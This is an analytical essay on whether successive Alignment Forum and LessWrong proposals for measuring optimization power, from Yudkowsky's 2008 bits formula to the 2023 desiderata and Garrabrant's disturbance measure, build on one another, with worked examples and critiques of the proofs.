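# Whether Alignment Forum attempts to define optimization build on one another

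## What did the first proposal define, and what was it for?

In research on the risks of AI, optimization is the process by which a system pushes the world toward particular outcomes. A chess program does this by choosing moves that lead to winning positions. Natural selection does it by preserving the rare mutations that help an organism leave descendants. A person building a house does it by putting timber and bricks into one of the few arrangements that keep out the rain. These processes work in very different ways, and natural selection has no foresight, but each produces an arrangement that would hardly ever arise by chance and that ranks high by some standard.

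People who warn about dangerous AI speak of "powerful optimizers" partly to avoid arguing over whether machines can think. In *Optimization* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist and a co-founder of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, held that the idea of a powerful optimization process is enough for discussing AI's effect on humanity. An AI that hacked into the internet, built molecular nanotechnology and wiped out humanity would be just as deadly even if someone insisted that it was only a machine and so not really intelligent. An AI with only a weak ability to steer events could do little harm or good. Yudkowsky added that powerful optimizers need not rank outcomes as people do, so some of them would steer toward futures that are bad for us.

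Yudkowsky was writing for a debate with the economist Robin Hanson in late 2008 about how suddenly a self-improving AI could overtake everyone else. Hanson doubted that it would be sudden. Both wrote on Overcoming Bias, which *In What Sense Is "Overcoming Bias" a Good Goal?* (2008) describes as a "multi-author blog". LessWrong, a public discussion site about reasoning and AI, opened in 2009 and took over Yudkowsky's posts and their comments. The Alignment Forum, which opened in 2018, is for research on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend. Anyone may read it, but only approved members may post, and its posts also appear on LessWrong. Writers on the two sites have since kept proposing definitions and measures of optimization, and nearly all of them link to Yudkowsky's, but it is harder to tell whether they use one another's results.

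### The measure

Yudkowsky first stated his measure on 13 September 2008, in *Optimization*. He explained it at more length on 27 October in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), the version that most later writers link to. The measure requires a preference ordering and a default distribution. The preference ordering ranks outcomes from worse to better, with ties allowed, but doesn't specify how much better one outcome is than another. The default distribution gives the probability each outcome would have if no optimization took place. If there are finitely many possible outcomes, the simplest default treats them all as equally likely.

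To score a result, take the outcome that actually came about, collect every outcome that ranks at least as high, and add up their default probabilities. The sum is the chance of doing that well by accident. Optimization power is the negative base-2 logarithm of this chance:

OP(x) = −log₂ P(y ≽ x)

Here x is the outcome achieved, P is the default distribution, and y ≽ x means that outcome y ranks at least as high as x. Each halving of the chance that an outcome drawn from P ranks at least as high as x adds one bit to the measure. LessWrong's wiki entry *Optimization* gives 19.9 bits for a result that random tries would match once in a million.

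Suppose there are eight equally likely outcomes and a process reaches the second best. Two of the eight are at least that good, so the chance of doing at least that well by default is one in four, and the process scores 2 bits. Reaching the best outcome would score 3 bits, and reaching the worst would score 0, since every outcome is at least as good as the worst. The scores depend on the default probabilities. If the two best outcomes had a combined probability of one half, reaching the second best would score only 1 bit.

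In a comment under the October post, a reader worked through a puzzle of this size and noticed that scores for independent tasks add up. A robot that solves the puzzle perfectly twice has hit one joint outcome in 64, so it scores 6 bits. It has done twice the work, but that doesn't make it twice as good at solving puzzles. The formula seems to measure the optimization exerted on a particular occasion better than the optimizer's lasting ability, although the word "power" suggests a lasting ability.

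The first proposal uses a ranking of outcomes, rather than the utility function usual in decision theory, because the scale of a utility function is arbitrary. A utility function gives each outcome a number, and so also fixes how much better one outcome is than another, but adding 3 to every number or multiplying them all by 5 leaves the preferences the same. In *Economic definition of intelligence* (2008), a follow-up post, Yudkowsky said he did not rate a mind by the average utility it achieves because the figures for two minds with different utility functions could not be compared. Bits can be compared because they measure how rare a result is, and a one-in-a-thousand result is equally rare whether a gardener or a chess player wanted it.

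A drawback of the measure is that it does not reflect the size of a gain. A commenter in the 2012 thread *How to measure optimisation power* described a problem whose solutions all have values between 0 and 1, with half of them worth at least 0.99. One bit of optimization is enough to reach 0.99, and another hundred bits can add at most 0.01. Yudkowsky did allow for utilities where an observer knows or can infer them. The observer can then score a plan by how small a fraction of all possible plans have equal or higher expected utility, but the score depends on the observer's own probabilities, and a smarter planner may have better ones.

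The October post also described the number as a kind of entropy, relative to what somebody cares about. For example, if a switch in an unknown position decides whether the world is saved or destroyed, forcing it into the right position removes one bit of uncertainty. By the second law of thermodynamics, that bit has to go somewhere, for instance into a photon of waste heat. Nobody cares about the photon, so by the preferences of the person at the switch, disorder has gone down, although physical entropy has not. A reader asked whether another mind might see the same event as a photon-maximizer bumping into a switch. The formula gives no way to choose between the two descriptions, because it takes the preference ordering as given.

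### From rare results to minds

Yudkowsky used the number to rank results, but he also interpreted it as how surprised an observer would be by a result this good if there were no optimizer. He concluded that highly optimized results are strong evidence of an optimizer, using the Bayesian principle that evidence favours whichever hypothesis made it more likely.

This measure can make chance look like optimization if the preferences are chosen after the fact. Any particular string of 30 coin flips has a chance of one in 2³⁰, so a mind that had wanted exactly that string would score 30 bits, and one can invent such a mind for any string that comes up. Hanson had raised the general worry under the September post, where he observed that without a narrow prior over possible preferences, any behaviour might count as optimizing something. Yudkowsky answered with the minimum message length principle,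 a version of Occam's razor under which the best theory is the one that allows the shortest total description of theory and data together. Describing a wish for one particular string takes as many bits as describing the string, so adding a mind to the theory doesn't shorten the total. If the coin produced the same string in the next 30 flips, and the 30 after that, the wish would need stating only once, and the description that included it would soon be shorter than one that listed every flip. Yudkowsky argued that most things worth calling optimizers have preferences that stay stable for longer than the period over which people observe them.

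*Measuring Optimization Power* used this test to decide when to take the "intentional stance". This is the philosopher Daniel Dennett's term, though the post does not mention him, for predicting a system's behavior by treating it as if it has beliefs and desires and acts sensibly on them. The post added the condition that no simpler description will do. Saying that a coin wants heads adds nothing if it always comes up heads. Talk of goals is useful when an observer can predict the end but not the steps. A spectator could be fairly sure that Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, would win without being able to predict its next move. By contrast, to know where billiard balls will stop, one normally has to follow every collision.

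This makes optimization depend partly on the observer. A sufficiently powerful mind could model a human brain as moving parts without needing to mention goals. Yudkowsky accepted this dependence and called the criterion more epistemic than physical.

It also means that in 2008 he offered both a formula that scores a single result and a test for when to call a process an optimizer. He told a commenter that for the test he looked for the same goal reached "across multiple occasions, conditions, and starting points". The formula doesn't refer to other occasions or starting points.

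Yudkowsky's last step was to define intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization". "Cross-domain" rules out narrow specialists: bees build hives and beavers build dams, but a person can watch both and build a dam with a honeycomb structure. "Efficient" takes into account the resources used. He wanted a definition that would apply to any mind, however unlike a human one, and he compared IQ tests to a flight-quality score standardized on the average pigeon, which would have been of little use to the Wright brothers. The trade-off for this generality, which he acknowledged, is that nobody can compute optimization power for a real-world problem. He meant the formula as an ideal for practical methods to approximate, like exact Bayesian updating.

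### The objections of 2008

Readers of the blog found most of the weak points within weeks. Tim Tyler, a frequent commenter, complained that the measure has no term for the number of trials, the time taken or the resources used. Exhaustive search, which tries every possibility and keeps the best, is usually the best algorithm by such a measure. A later commenter replied that time does count indirectly, since an AI that must deliver within a year gets no credit for a search that takes longer. That is true, but it doesn't distinguish between two programs that both finish in time, one in a second and the other in eleven months.

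Yudkowsky's September post already contained a remedy, which was to measure intelligence by dividing optimization power by the resources used. He had once heard a senior AI researcher suggest rating AI systems by their memory, processing power and sensory bandwidth, and he thought this counted resources in a system's favor when they should count against it. Dividing by resources also gave the result he wanted for evolution, which has produced butterflies but is still stupid by human standards because it needed billions of years and a planet's worth of organisms.

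Hanson did not think division was the right operation. He said an economist would describe output as a function of several inputs and ask how much it rises when one of them increases. In *Economic definition of intelligence*, Yudkowsky conceded that dividing by resources was "a very naive method". He gave the example of one mind that gets 40 bits from a trillion computing steps and another that gets 80 bits from two trillion. The ratios are equal, but the second mind is probably far better designed, because bits are logarithmic and computing steps are not. Random guessing finds a 40-bit result about once in 1.1 trillion tries, so if each guess takes one step, the first mind does about as well as chance. Random guessing would take about a trillion times longer to find an 80-bit result, but the second mind needs only twice as many steps as the first.

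Yudkowsky had no better formula to replace the ratio. He did not accept Hanson's alternative, which values inputs and outputs at market prices, because someone has to be clever enough to set those prices. He thought he might have to settle for a partial ordering, in which one mind is more intelligent than another if it does better with the same resources. Despite Yudkowsky's doubts about the ratio, Muehlhauser (2012), writing on AI risk, adopted "optimization power divided by resources used" as the meaning of intelligence.

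Other objections concerned the space of possibilities. Tyler thought the score depended mostly on the size of that space. Phil Goetz, also commenting on the September post, gave the example of finding the point closest to zero in a space with many dimensions. Enlarging the space makes the problem no harder, since any program that moves downhill will get there, but it raises the score. With ten dimensions and a uniform default, doubling the range of every coordinate makes the space 2¹⁰ times larger, so reaching the same point scores ten more bits.

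Shane Legg, an AI researcher who later co-founded DeepMind, argued that a tiny target in a huge space can be trivial to hit if the space slopes smoothly toward it, while a larger target in a smaller space can be practically impossible to hit if the slopes are missing or misleading. He agreed that one could convert the hard space into an easy one, and so compare the two on equal terms, by listing all the points in order of preference, but he said that whoever makes such a list has already solved the problem.

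Yudkowsky answered that Legg was conflating the difficulty of a problem, the optimization power exerted on it, and the intelligence used to solve it. Deep Blue's programmers worked hard once and could then win a game by pressing a button, but Deep Blue still exerted optimization power in every game. He thought Kasparov should be compared with Deep Blue, and the programmers' effort considered separately. Legg was not persuaded, because Yudkowsky had introduced the number as a way to quantify the power of a mind, and a very simple program on modest hardware could get an enormous score without being a powerful mind in any reasonable sense. Legg seems to have the stronger argument. Yudkowsky's distinctions preserve the formula as a measure of how rare a result is, but they give up most of the claim that it measures the power of a mind.

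Much the same thing happened under the October post, where a reader whom Yudkowsky addressed as Toby compared two tasks, each with an output of ten million bits. In the first, no two neighbouring bits may differ, so only two strings qualify, all ones and all zeros, and success scores 9,999,999 bits. In the second, the output must play as a pleasant song when read as an MP3 file. Far more strings qualify, so the score is lower, yet the first task takes a few lines of code and the second takes real skill. Yudkowsky replied that the first looks easy only to someone who has already seen the shortcut, and that it is the harder task for a searcher who submits random strings to a black box and gets back only "pass" or "fail". Another reader pointed out that graded scores would make the first task easier again, since the searcher could then fix the string one bit at a time. So the difficulty depends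 on what feedback the searcher gets, which the formula does not take into account.

One commenter could not see what separated optimization power from wealth, which also lets people reach unlikely goals. Another replied that wealth is a way of outsourcing intelligence, as when people buy a phone that clever engineers designed. Yudkowsky answered that he did not equate intelligence with raw bits in an arbitrary domain, and that he would discuss this in his next post, on efficiency across domains. Separating intelligence from power resolves some of the cases that readers raised. A man who loses his limbs becomes less powerful but no less intelligent, as Yudkowsky told one of them. The case of a village idiot who learns the password to a huge abandoned bank account is harder. He can now bring about far more than Einstein could, using very few resources, unless the money itself counts as a resource.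 Dividing by resources requires first deciding which things are resources and which are part of the mind, and readers kept returning to that boundary. One imagined two identical computers buried on the Moon, only one of them with enough energy within reach to dig itself out, and asked whether they were equally powerful.

The most technical objection concerned the Bayesian reading. An observer who wants to know whether an optimizer was at work needs a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the actual result given an optimizer divided by its probability given none. Yudkowsky's formula instead gives a tail probability, the chance of a result at least this good with no optimizer present. A comment under *Measuring Optimization Power* compared treating the second as the first to the familiar fallacy about p-values in statistics, which are also tail probabilities. Suppose every optimizer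 is known to achieve at least 100 bits, and a 10-bit result turns up. That result is evidence against an optimizer, because no optimizer would have stopped at 10 bits, even though results that good occur by chance only once in 1,024 times.

A very small p-value does not guarantee a convincing likelihood ratio, because the two have no one-to-one relation. *On the relation between likelihood ratios and p-values for testing success probabilities* (2024) makes this point about the "five sigma" standard of particle physics, a p-value of roughly 3 in 10 million, or nearly 22 bits on Yudkowsky's scale.

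The commenter also noted that the argument works if an optimizer is as likely to achieve any one number of bits as any other. More bits are then stronger evidence, because each added bit halves the probability of getting the result by chance, while the probability of an optimizer achieving it stays the same. Yudkowsky had not stated this assumption, and the thread contains no reply from him on this point. To weigh a result as evidence, an observer needs both the default distribution and a distribution over the outcomes an optimizer would produce, and the 2008 measure includes only the first.

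## What came of the attempts to repair that measure?

In 2012 Stuart Armstrong, who wrote about AI risk on LessWrong, asked whether anyone had a fully defined measure of optimization power that people agreed on. In *How to measure optimisation power* he complained that the existing definition was not rigorous and ignored how good a solution was. Readers suggested alternatives but did not agree on one. One preferred a test by Shane Legg. Another pointed to a definition that averages an agent's performance over environments generated by random programs, which nobody can compute. Someone else suggested putting several optimizers in a room and seeing whose goal state the room ended up in.

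One reply sharpened the 2008 objection that bits do not measure ability by comparing two programs. The first finds a number y for which x + y = z, which takes only subtraction. The second efficiently finds truth values that satisfy any logical formula, and such a program would be enormously powerful. Yet if the two tasks are chosen so that a random guesser has the same chance at each, both programs score the same number of bits.

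In a follow-up, Armstrong asked how to score an uncertain result. If the eight equally likely outcomes of the earlier example have utilities from 0 to 7, an even gamble between the best (3 bits) and the fourth best (1 bit) averages 2 bits, the same as getting the second best for certain. Raising the best outcome's utility to ten trillion makes the gamble worth vastly more than the certain second best, but the scores don't change because the ranking of outcomes doesn't. If the second best is then raised to ten trillion minus one, the scores are still equal, even though the certain outcome is now worth about twice as much as the gamble.

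Armstrong also tried treating every gamble as a separate outcome, with the default spread evenly over all of them. This made things worse, because getting the best outcome for certain then has a default probability of zero and scores infinitely many bits. He offered no general replacement, but suggested that the gap between a system's ordinary score and its score when humans try to stop it might be a better measure of power.

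Alex Altair, also writing in 2012, dropped the ranking and started from expected utility, the average utility of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. *Optimisation Measures* (2023), the second of two posts by the alignment researchers Matt MacDermott and Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, restates his proposal. Altair wanted optimization power to be positive exactly when expected utility is rising, and he wanted a constant positive power to make expected utility grow exponentially. He tentatively proposed the rate of change of expected utility divided by its absolute size:

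OP = (dE(u)/dt) / |E(u)|

If this equals a constant k and expected utility starts out positive, then expected utility grows as e^(kt), as Altair wanted. But a utility function has no natural zero. Raising expected utility from 10 to 11 scores 0.1. Adding 90 to every utility changes no preference, but the same improvement then goes from 100 to 101 and scores 0.01. If expected utility starts below zero, a constant positive power brings it ever closer to zero but never past it. The later LessWrong post *What is optimization power, formally?* judged Altair's attempt promising but inconclusive.

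### Utility as description length

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who posts as johnswentworth, used information theory to approach the problem in *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* (2021). He proposed that optimizing a system means pushing it into states that have short descriptions under some fixed code. A code gives each possible state of the world a string of bits. An efficient code gives short strings to likely states, much as Morse code uses one dot for the letter e and four symbols for q. If a model M assigns a state x the probability M(x), the best length for its string is −log₂ M(x) bits. Someone who turns a pile of lumber into a house shortens the description of the world, provided the code gives short strings to states with a house in them.

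This turns out to be the same thing as maximizing expected utility. Given a utility function u over finitely many states, pick any positive number α and let each state's probability grow exponentially with its utility:

M(x) = 2^(αu(x)) / Z

Here Z is the sum of 2^(αu(y)) over all states y, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives the length of each description:

−log₂ M(x) = log₂ Z − αu(x)

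Averaging over whatever distribution the world actually has then gives:

average length = log₂ Z − αE(u)

Z does not depend on the action, so an action minimizes the average description length exactly when it maximizes expected utility. For example, suppose three states have utilities 0, 3 and 4, and α is 1. Their weights are 1, 8 and 16, which add up to 25, so their descriptions take 4.64, 1.64 and 0.64 bits. Moving from the worst state to the best shortens the description by 4 bits and raises utility by 4.

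Wentworth wanted a better foundation for theories of agency, and one attraction of the new form was that the average length is the sum of two familiar quantities. The first is the entropy of the world's actual distribution, which measures how unpredictable it is, and the second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of that distribution from M. The KL divergence of a distribution A from a distribution B, written D(A‖B), is the average of log₂(A(x)/B(x)) over states drawn from A. It is the average number of extra bits per state needed to encode states from A with a code designed for B. When entropy cannot change, maximizing utility means bringing the world's distribution as close to M as possible. Wentworth suspected that the neuroscientist Karl Friston had already said this, and MacDermott later confirmed in a comment that the same expression appears in Friston's theory, often with M built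 from a utility function in the same way.

In the comments, Daniel Kokotajlo asked about utilities with no upper limit, such as the number of paperclips in the world, for which Z is infinite. Wentworth answered that one can leave the weights unnormalized and count only the difference in bits between the lengths of two descriptions. Another commenter, localdeity, compared putting ten heavy rocks in the bottom row of a wall of cubbyholes with putting them in the top row. Both narrow down the rocks' positions equally, but lifting them to the top takes more work. Wentworth replied that energy spent on the rocks is no longer available for optimizing anything else, so the description has to include the rest of the world. Tyler had complained in 2008 that Yudkowsky's formula ignored resources, and Wentworth's answer accounts for them only if someone supplies this larger description.

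localdeity's other example matters more for measurement. Imagine a world with 2¹⁰⁰ possible states, a quarter of which somebody hates. Ruling out the hated states shortens the description from 100 bits to 99.58, however strongly that person hates them. Wentworth thought this was a feature. Utility functions have no natural scale, he said, so they cannot show whether a change is large or small, whereas compression can.

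However, the 0.42 bits saved here come from Yudkowsky's formula, which gives −log₂(3/4) because three quarters of the states are acceptable. Wentworth's construction gives a different figure. If the hated states have utility 0 and the others have utility 1, going from a uniform default to a state that is certain to be acceptable raises expected utility from 0.75 to 1, which saves 0.25α bits. The person's preferences don't determine α, so the saving could be 0.25 bits (if α is 1) or 25 bits (if α is 100).

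*Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), the first of MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel's posts, makes the general point that under Wentworth's construction, the number of bits by which one action beats another is just the difference in their expected utilities, on an arbitrary scale. Multiplying every utility by ten multiplies the bits by ten. Wentworth's equivalence is correct, and he had noted in 2021 that each utility function corresponds to a family of models, one for each α, but he had not drawn this conclusion.

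### Giving credit for the size of a gain

The two posts of 2023 are the most systematic part of this line of work. Claude Shannon had turned "information" from a vague word into a quantity that people could measure in bits in any setting, and MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel wanted to know whether somebody could do the same for optimization. Their setup has a default distribution P and, for each action, a distribution Q over the outcomes it might lead to. They extended Yudkowsky's measure to actions by averaging the bits of each outcome over Q.

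They also wanted a measure that responds to the size of a gain. In *Towards Measures of Optimisation* they argued that reaching the second best of three outcomes should count for more when it is almost as good as the best than when it is barely better than the worst. Yudkowsky's formula gives it the same score in both cases. Their first repair replaced default probability with default utility. Let w be the worst outcome and measure every utility from there. Then ask what share of the default's expected utility comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved:

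share(x) = Σ P(y)(u(y) − u(w)) over all y with u(y) ≥ u(x), divided by the same sum over all y

The score is −log₂ of this share. Shifting or rescaling the utilities doesn't change it. The authors still rejected it because it depends on the worst outcome, even if that outcome is impossible. They said that adding an imaginary, terrible outcome with probability zero could make the score arbitrarily low.

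The dependence is real, but it goes the other way. With three equally likely outcomes of utility 0, 3 and 4, the best scores 0.81 bits because it supplies 4/7 of the total utility. Adding an impossible outcome with utility −1,000 makes the three real outcomes almost equally valuable by comparison, so the best supplies about a third of the total and scores 1.58 bits. As the impossible outcome gets worse, every score approaches the one that Yudkowsky's formula gives. The repair also fails on the case that motivated it. The worst of three outcomes contributes nothing to the total, so the top two together always supply all of it, and the second best scores zero bits whether it is nearly as good as the best or hardly better than the worst.

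Readers suggested other repairs. One proposed measuring how rare the new expected utility would have been under the old distribution of utilities, but withdrew the idea with "Oh, whoops" when somebody replied that this was Yudkowsky's definition and kept only the ranking. The two definitions actually agree only when the result is a single certain outcome. With utilities 0, 3 and 4, an even gamble between the worst and the best has an expected utility of 2. Two of the three default outcomes match or beat that, so the gamble scores 0.58 bits. If the middle utility is 1 instead of 3, only one outcome reaches 2, and the gamble scores 1.58 bits. The ranking is the same in both cases, so the proposed formula uses the sizes of the utilities, although the score changes in jumps.

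Another reader suggested measuring an action's gain in standard deviations of default utility instead of bits. Shifting or rescaling utility doesn't change this measure either, and impossible outcomes don't affect it. A further suggestion was to set the default at 0 and the best possible outcome at 1. The authors didn't reply to either proposal in the thread, but both were close to what their next post proved.

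### The requirements and the theorem

In *Optimisation Measures*, published in August 2023, MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel began by stating what a good measure must do. Such requirements, fixed before anyone chooses a formula, are desiderata. Shannon had justified his measure of information in this way. Write E_P(u) for expected utility under the default and E_Q(u) for expected utility under the achieved distribution. There are six formal desiderata and one informal one:

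1. Continuity: a small change in P, Q or u makes only a small change in the score.
2. Invariance under positive scaling: multiplying every utility by the same positive number leaves the score alone.
3. Invariance under translation: so does adding the same number to every utility.
4. Zero for unchanged expected utility: if E_Q(u) = E_P(u), the score is 0.
5. Strict monotonicity: of two achieved distributions, the one with higher expected utility scores higher.
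6. Convex-linearity: the score of a probabilistic mixture of two distributions is the weighted average of their scores.
7. "Interesting and not weird": the measure should lead to insights that are hard to get from utility functions directly, and it should not depend on things like the utility of an impossible outcome.

The sixth condition is included because of Shannon entropy, which is the average information in single outcomes. The condition holds exactly when the score of a distribution is likewise the average of the scores for single outcomes.

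Proposition 1 in the post is that a measure meets the first six desiderata if and only if it is the expected value, under Q, of a normalized version of the utility function. "Normalized" means that for each default one picks a shift that gives the default an expected utility of zero, and a scale that varies continuously with the default and the preferences. The result can be written as a single formula:

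OP(P, Q, u) = c(P, u) × (E_Q(u) − E_P(u))

The factor c is positive, stays the same when one adds a constant to u, and halves when one doubles u.

The proof is short. Convex-linearity means that a distribution's score is the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' scores. Strict monotonicity means that these averages rank distributions as expected utility does. By a theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, two functions on outcomes whose averages rank all distributions the same way can differ only by a shift and a positive rescaling. So the outcome scores are the original utilities, shifted and rescaled. The fourth desideratum fixes the shift, which leaves only the unit of measurement free.

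The suggestion to count standard deviations fits this pattern, with c equal to 1 divided by the standard deviation of utility under the default. If the utilities are 0, 3 and 4 and the default is uniform, getting the middle outcome for certain scores 0.39, and an even gamble between the worst and the best scores −0.20. But the score is undefined if the default is certain to produce one outcome, because the standard deviation is then zero.

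The post's subtitle refers to an "impossibility", and its introduction says that the desiderata cannot all hold at once. The theorem is weaker, because it only describes which measures satisfy six of the desiderata. The conflict arises only with the seventh, which is informal. The authors found a rescaled gain in expected utility uninteresting, but acknowledged that a cleverer choice of c might still give something worthwhile. They fairly described the proposition as "moderately strong evidence" that no measure could meet all seven.

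### A gap in the theorem

Read literally, though, the formal desiderata contradict one another, for a reason the authors did not intend. Their set of utility functions includes every assignment of numbers to outcomes, even constant ones, which value all outcomes equally. If we keep halving any utility function, scale invariance keeps the score the same while the utilities approach zero everywhere. By continuity, the score must then equal the score for the function that is zero everywhere. Expected utility never changes under that function, so by the fourth desideratum its score is 0. So every score is 0 for every utility function, and strict monotonicity fails whenever two outcomes differ in value.

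No measure satisfies all six desiderata, and for the same reason no normalized utility function varies continuously across the constant case. Proposition 1 is still true, but only because neither side of its "if and only if" ever holds.

A footnote on continuity touches on the problem but doesn't solve it. According to the footnote, the ordinary notion of closeness between utility functions is the only reasonable one when there are finitely many outcomes. But under that notion, repeatedly halving a utility function brings it ever closer to a constant. The post's example of a normalization divides by the difference in utility between two chosen outcomes. If the two are equally good, the score can be infinite, zero or minus infinity under another footnote, so it jumps as their utilities pass each other. If the outcome chosen as the higher one is actually the lower, the divisor is negative and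 the example ranks everything backwards.

Readers of the post caught smaller errors. One noticed that the scaling condition allowed multiplication by zero, and the authors restricted it to positive numbers. No other function can now be rescaled into a constant one, but rescaling can still bring a function as close to constant as one likes. Another reader found that adding a constant to the utility function changed the result of the example's formula, and the authors corrected that too. No one in the thread discusses constant utility functions.

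Leaving constant functions out of the set closes the gap. The gain in expected utility divided by the difference between the best and worst utility then satisfies all six desiderata, and the proof of Proposition 1 works. But this measure has the defect the authors feared, because a terrible outcome with probability zero widens the range and can bring the score arbitrarily close to zero.

### What the 2008 measure gets wrong

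*Optimisation Measures* also tests the older proposals against its list. Yudkowsky's measure, averaged over the achieved distribution, satisfies both invariance conditions and convex-linearity. It fails continuity, strict monotonicity, and the requirement that the measure be zero when expected utility is unchanged. The paper proves the failure of strict monotonicity with a small counterexample in which three outcomes are equally likely by default and have utilities 0, 3 and 4.

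Getting the middle outcome for certain gives an expected utility of 3. Two of the three outcomes are at least that good, so it scores −log₂(2/3), or 0.58 bits. An even gamble between the worst and the best outcome has an expected utility of 2. The worst scores 0 bits and the best scores log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, so the gamble averages 0.79 bits. The measure therefore counts the gamble as more optimization, even though its expected utility is lower.

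The same example shows how the fourth desideratum fails. A process that changes nothing leaves each outcome with a probability of one third and scores 0.72 bits on average. This is higher than the score of a process that secures the middle outcome, even though changing nothing gives an expected utility of only 2.33.

Armstrong had made essentially the same objection in 2012 with his example of ten trillion units of utility, and *Towards Measures of Optimisation* has a footnote pointing to a post of his for related discussion. The 2023 paper's contribution was to name the property that fails. The failure also extends beyond its counterexample. If the middle utility changes from 3 to 1, the ranking stays the same, but the certain middle outcome is now worth 1 and the gamble 2, so the gamble now has the higher expected utility. A measure that uses only the ranking must give the same result in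 both cases, so it is wrong in at least one. Therefore, no refinement of the 2008 formula that uses only a preference ordering can satisfy strict monotonicity.

Whether this counts against Yudkowsky depends on what the measure is for. He scored single outcomes, and the authors acknowledged in a footnote that they had added the averaging themselves. Altair rejected the premise that optimization involves utilities. In comments under both posts, he argued that optimization is a system's state moving up an ordering, and that numbers are needed only by agents that must choose between gambles. For example, with states ranked A to E, an agent might have to choose between two gambles. One gives a 30% chance of B and a 70% chance of D, and the other gives a 40% chance of A and a 60% chance of E. To choose, the agent needs to know how much better E is than D. Natural selection never faces that choice,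 since it produces mutations and some of them die out. One reader replied that if Altair was right, the supposed deficiency of Yudkowsky's definition was perhaps not so big.

Another reader objected to the desiderata by asking why optimization should follow expected utility at all. Suppose someone who wants money can either take a menial job or rob a person at gunpoint and get away with it, and the job pays more. Strict monotonicity then implies that the robbery takes less optimization, although it is surely harder to carry out. The reply was that one might want to credit only useful optimization. The 2008 measure was based on how hard a result is to get by chance, while the 2023 desiderata require the score to track how good the result is, so the two programs were partly about different things.

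### Garrabrant's alternative

If the six desiderata lead back to expected utility, one way to avoid this is to drop one of them. Scott Garrabrant, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, suggested a measure that drops convex-linearity. It first defines disturbance, without reference to goals, as how far an action moves the world from the default. The optimization in a result is then the smallest disturbance that could have produced something at least as good. An action that changes the world drastically for a small improvement counts as little optimization, because a much smaller disturbance could have done as well.

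*Optimisation Measures* uses KL divergence for the disturbance:

OP⁺(P, Q, u) = the smallest D(P‖R) among all distributions R with E_R(u) ≥ E_Q(u)

In the example with utilities 0, 3 and 4, the distribution closest to the uniform default with an expected utility of 3 gives the outcomes probabilities of 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2. Its divergence from the default is 0.14 bits, which is the score for securing the middle outcome. An even gamble between the worst and best outcomes has a lower expected utility than the default, so OP⁺ gives it 0. In such cases the full measure also subtracts a penalty, the smallest disturbance that would raise the achieved distribution's expected utility to the default's. The gamble's penalty is 0.02 bits, so its total score is −0.02. The measure therefore correctly ranks the middle outcome above the gamble, unlike Yudkowsky's.

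The drawback is that single outcomes no longer have scores of their own. Suppose a coin lands heads half the time by default, and somebody wants heads. Raising the chance of heads to 90% scores 0.74 bits. Tossing a second, fair coin to decide whether to do this or leave the first coin alone gives a 70% chance of heads. Convex-linearity would require a score of half of 0.74, or 0.37 bits, but the formula gives 0.13. The paper compares the measure to an entropy without an underlying notion of information.

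They thought the measure interesting and "not obviously weird", but it gives infinitely many bits for forcing the coin to land heads every time, because D(P‖R) is infinite whenever R excludes something that the default allows. Yudkowsky's measure gives 1 bit in the same case. Reversing the divergence to D(R‖P) would also give 1 bit, and they left room for other notions of disturbance.

Their proof that the full measure is strictly monotonic also has a gap. They worked through the case of gains and wrote that the case of losses was similar, but it differs because the penalty depends on the shape of the achieved distribution as well as on its expected utility. Suppose three outcomes have utilities 0, 2 and 4, and the default has an expected utility of 2.2. Getting the middle outcome for certain is a loss of 0.2, and undoing that loss means moving at least a tenth of the probability elsewhere,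 so the score is −0.15 bits. A gamble with a 51% chance of the worst outcome and a 49% chance of the best has a lower expected utility, 1.96, but it gets a higher score, about −0.01 bits, because a slight shift in the odds brings it back to 2.2.

The measure could be repaired using a footnote in the post, which suggests measuring deliberate harm, as opposed to accidental damage, by the least disturbance needed to do even worse. If that means the least disturbance of the default that would do at least as badly as the achieved result, the penalty depends only on how low expected utility has fallen, and strict monotonicity holds for losses as well. The measure must still exclude constant utility functions, for the same reason that affects Proposition 1.

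### The end of the project and who continued it

MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel ended *Optimisation Measures* by doubting the project's premise. They thought utility functions might already be the right mathematical object, since they measure optimization directly, whereas probability does not measure information directly. Or, as Altair held, the right definition might have nothing to do with utility functions. They also worried that copying Shannon put form before substance, and that the search for a definition needed clear uses to provide feedback. They did not plan to continue the work for the time being and invited others to "take up the baton".

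They left later researchers the problem of finding desiderata for a series of optimization events. Shannon required the information in two independent events to add up, and they expected something similar to hold for optimization. In a footnote, they suggest that if the world goes from distribution P₁ to P₂ and then to P₃, the scores of the two steps should add up to the score of the whole.

Combined with Proposition 1, that condition requires the gain from P₂ to P₃ to count at the same rate whether one measures it from P₁ or from P₂, so the factor c cannot depend on the default. That rules out counting in standard deviations and leaves only the change in expected utility divided by a unit that depends on the utility function. The most promising extension of the project thus strengthens its negative result, unless one gives up convex-linearity, as Garrabrant did.

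There is little sign that anyone else continued this work. A post's pingbacks, the automatic list of later posts and comments that link to it, give some idea of its use. As of July 2026, the list under *Towards Measures of Optimisation* contained its own sequel and a November 2023 survey of alignment research that appeared on two forums, along with three items from 2025 and 2026. Two of those three are comments, from October 2025 and March 2026. The March comment is under *LLMs as giant lookup tables of shallow circuits*, a post about how language models compute. Someone in that discussion doubted whether bits of optimization pressure from successive steps add up, which is close to the question *Towards Measures of Optimisation* had left open, but nobody there tried to settle it. The remaining item, *Hacks, heuristics, and frameworks*, is an essay on self-improvement and is unrelated to measuring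 optimization.

*Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024), which came out of AI Safety Camp, a program for new researchers, is the nearest thing to a continuation. It credits Altair and Yudkowsky but does not mention the 2023 posts. It examines how well a bare ordering of states can serve to compare agents, and finds problems even when chance plays no part. Someone has to choose when to compare the results. An ordering supplies no numbers to average over an agent's whole path, so one can pick out only the best state on the path, the worst, or one at some fixed rank in between. An agent that lets things get worse for a while to improve them later can come out ahead or behind depending on that choice.

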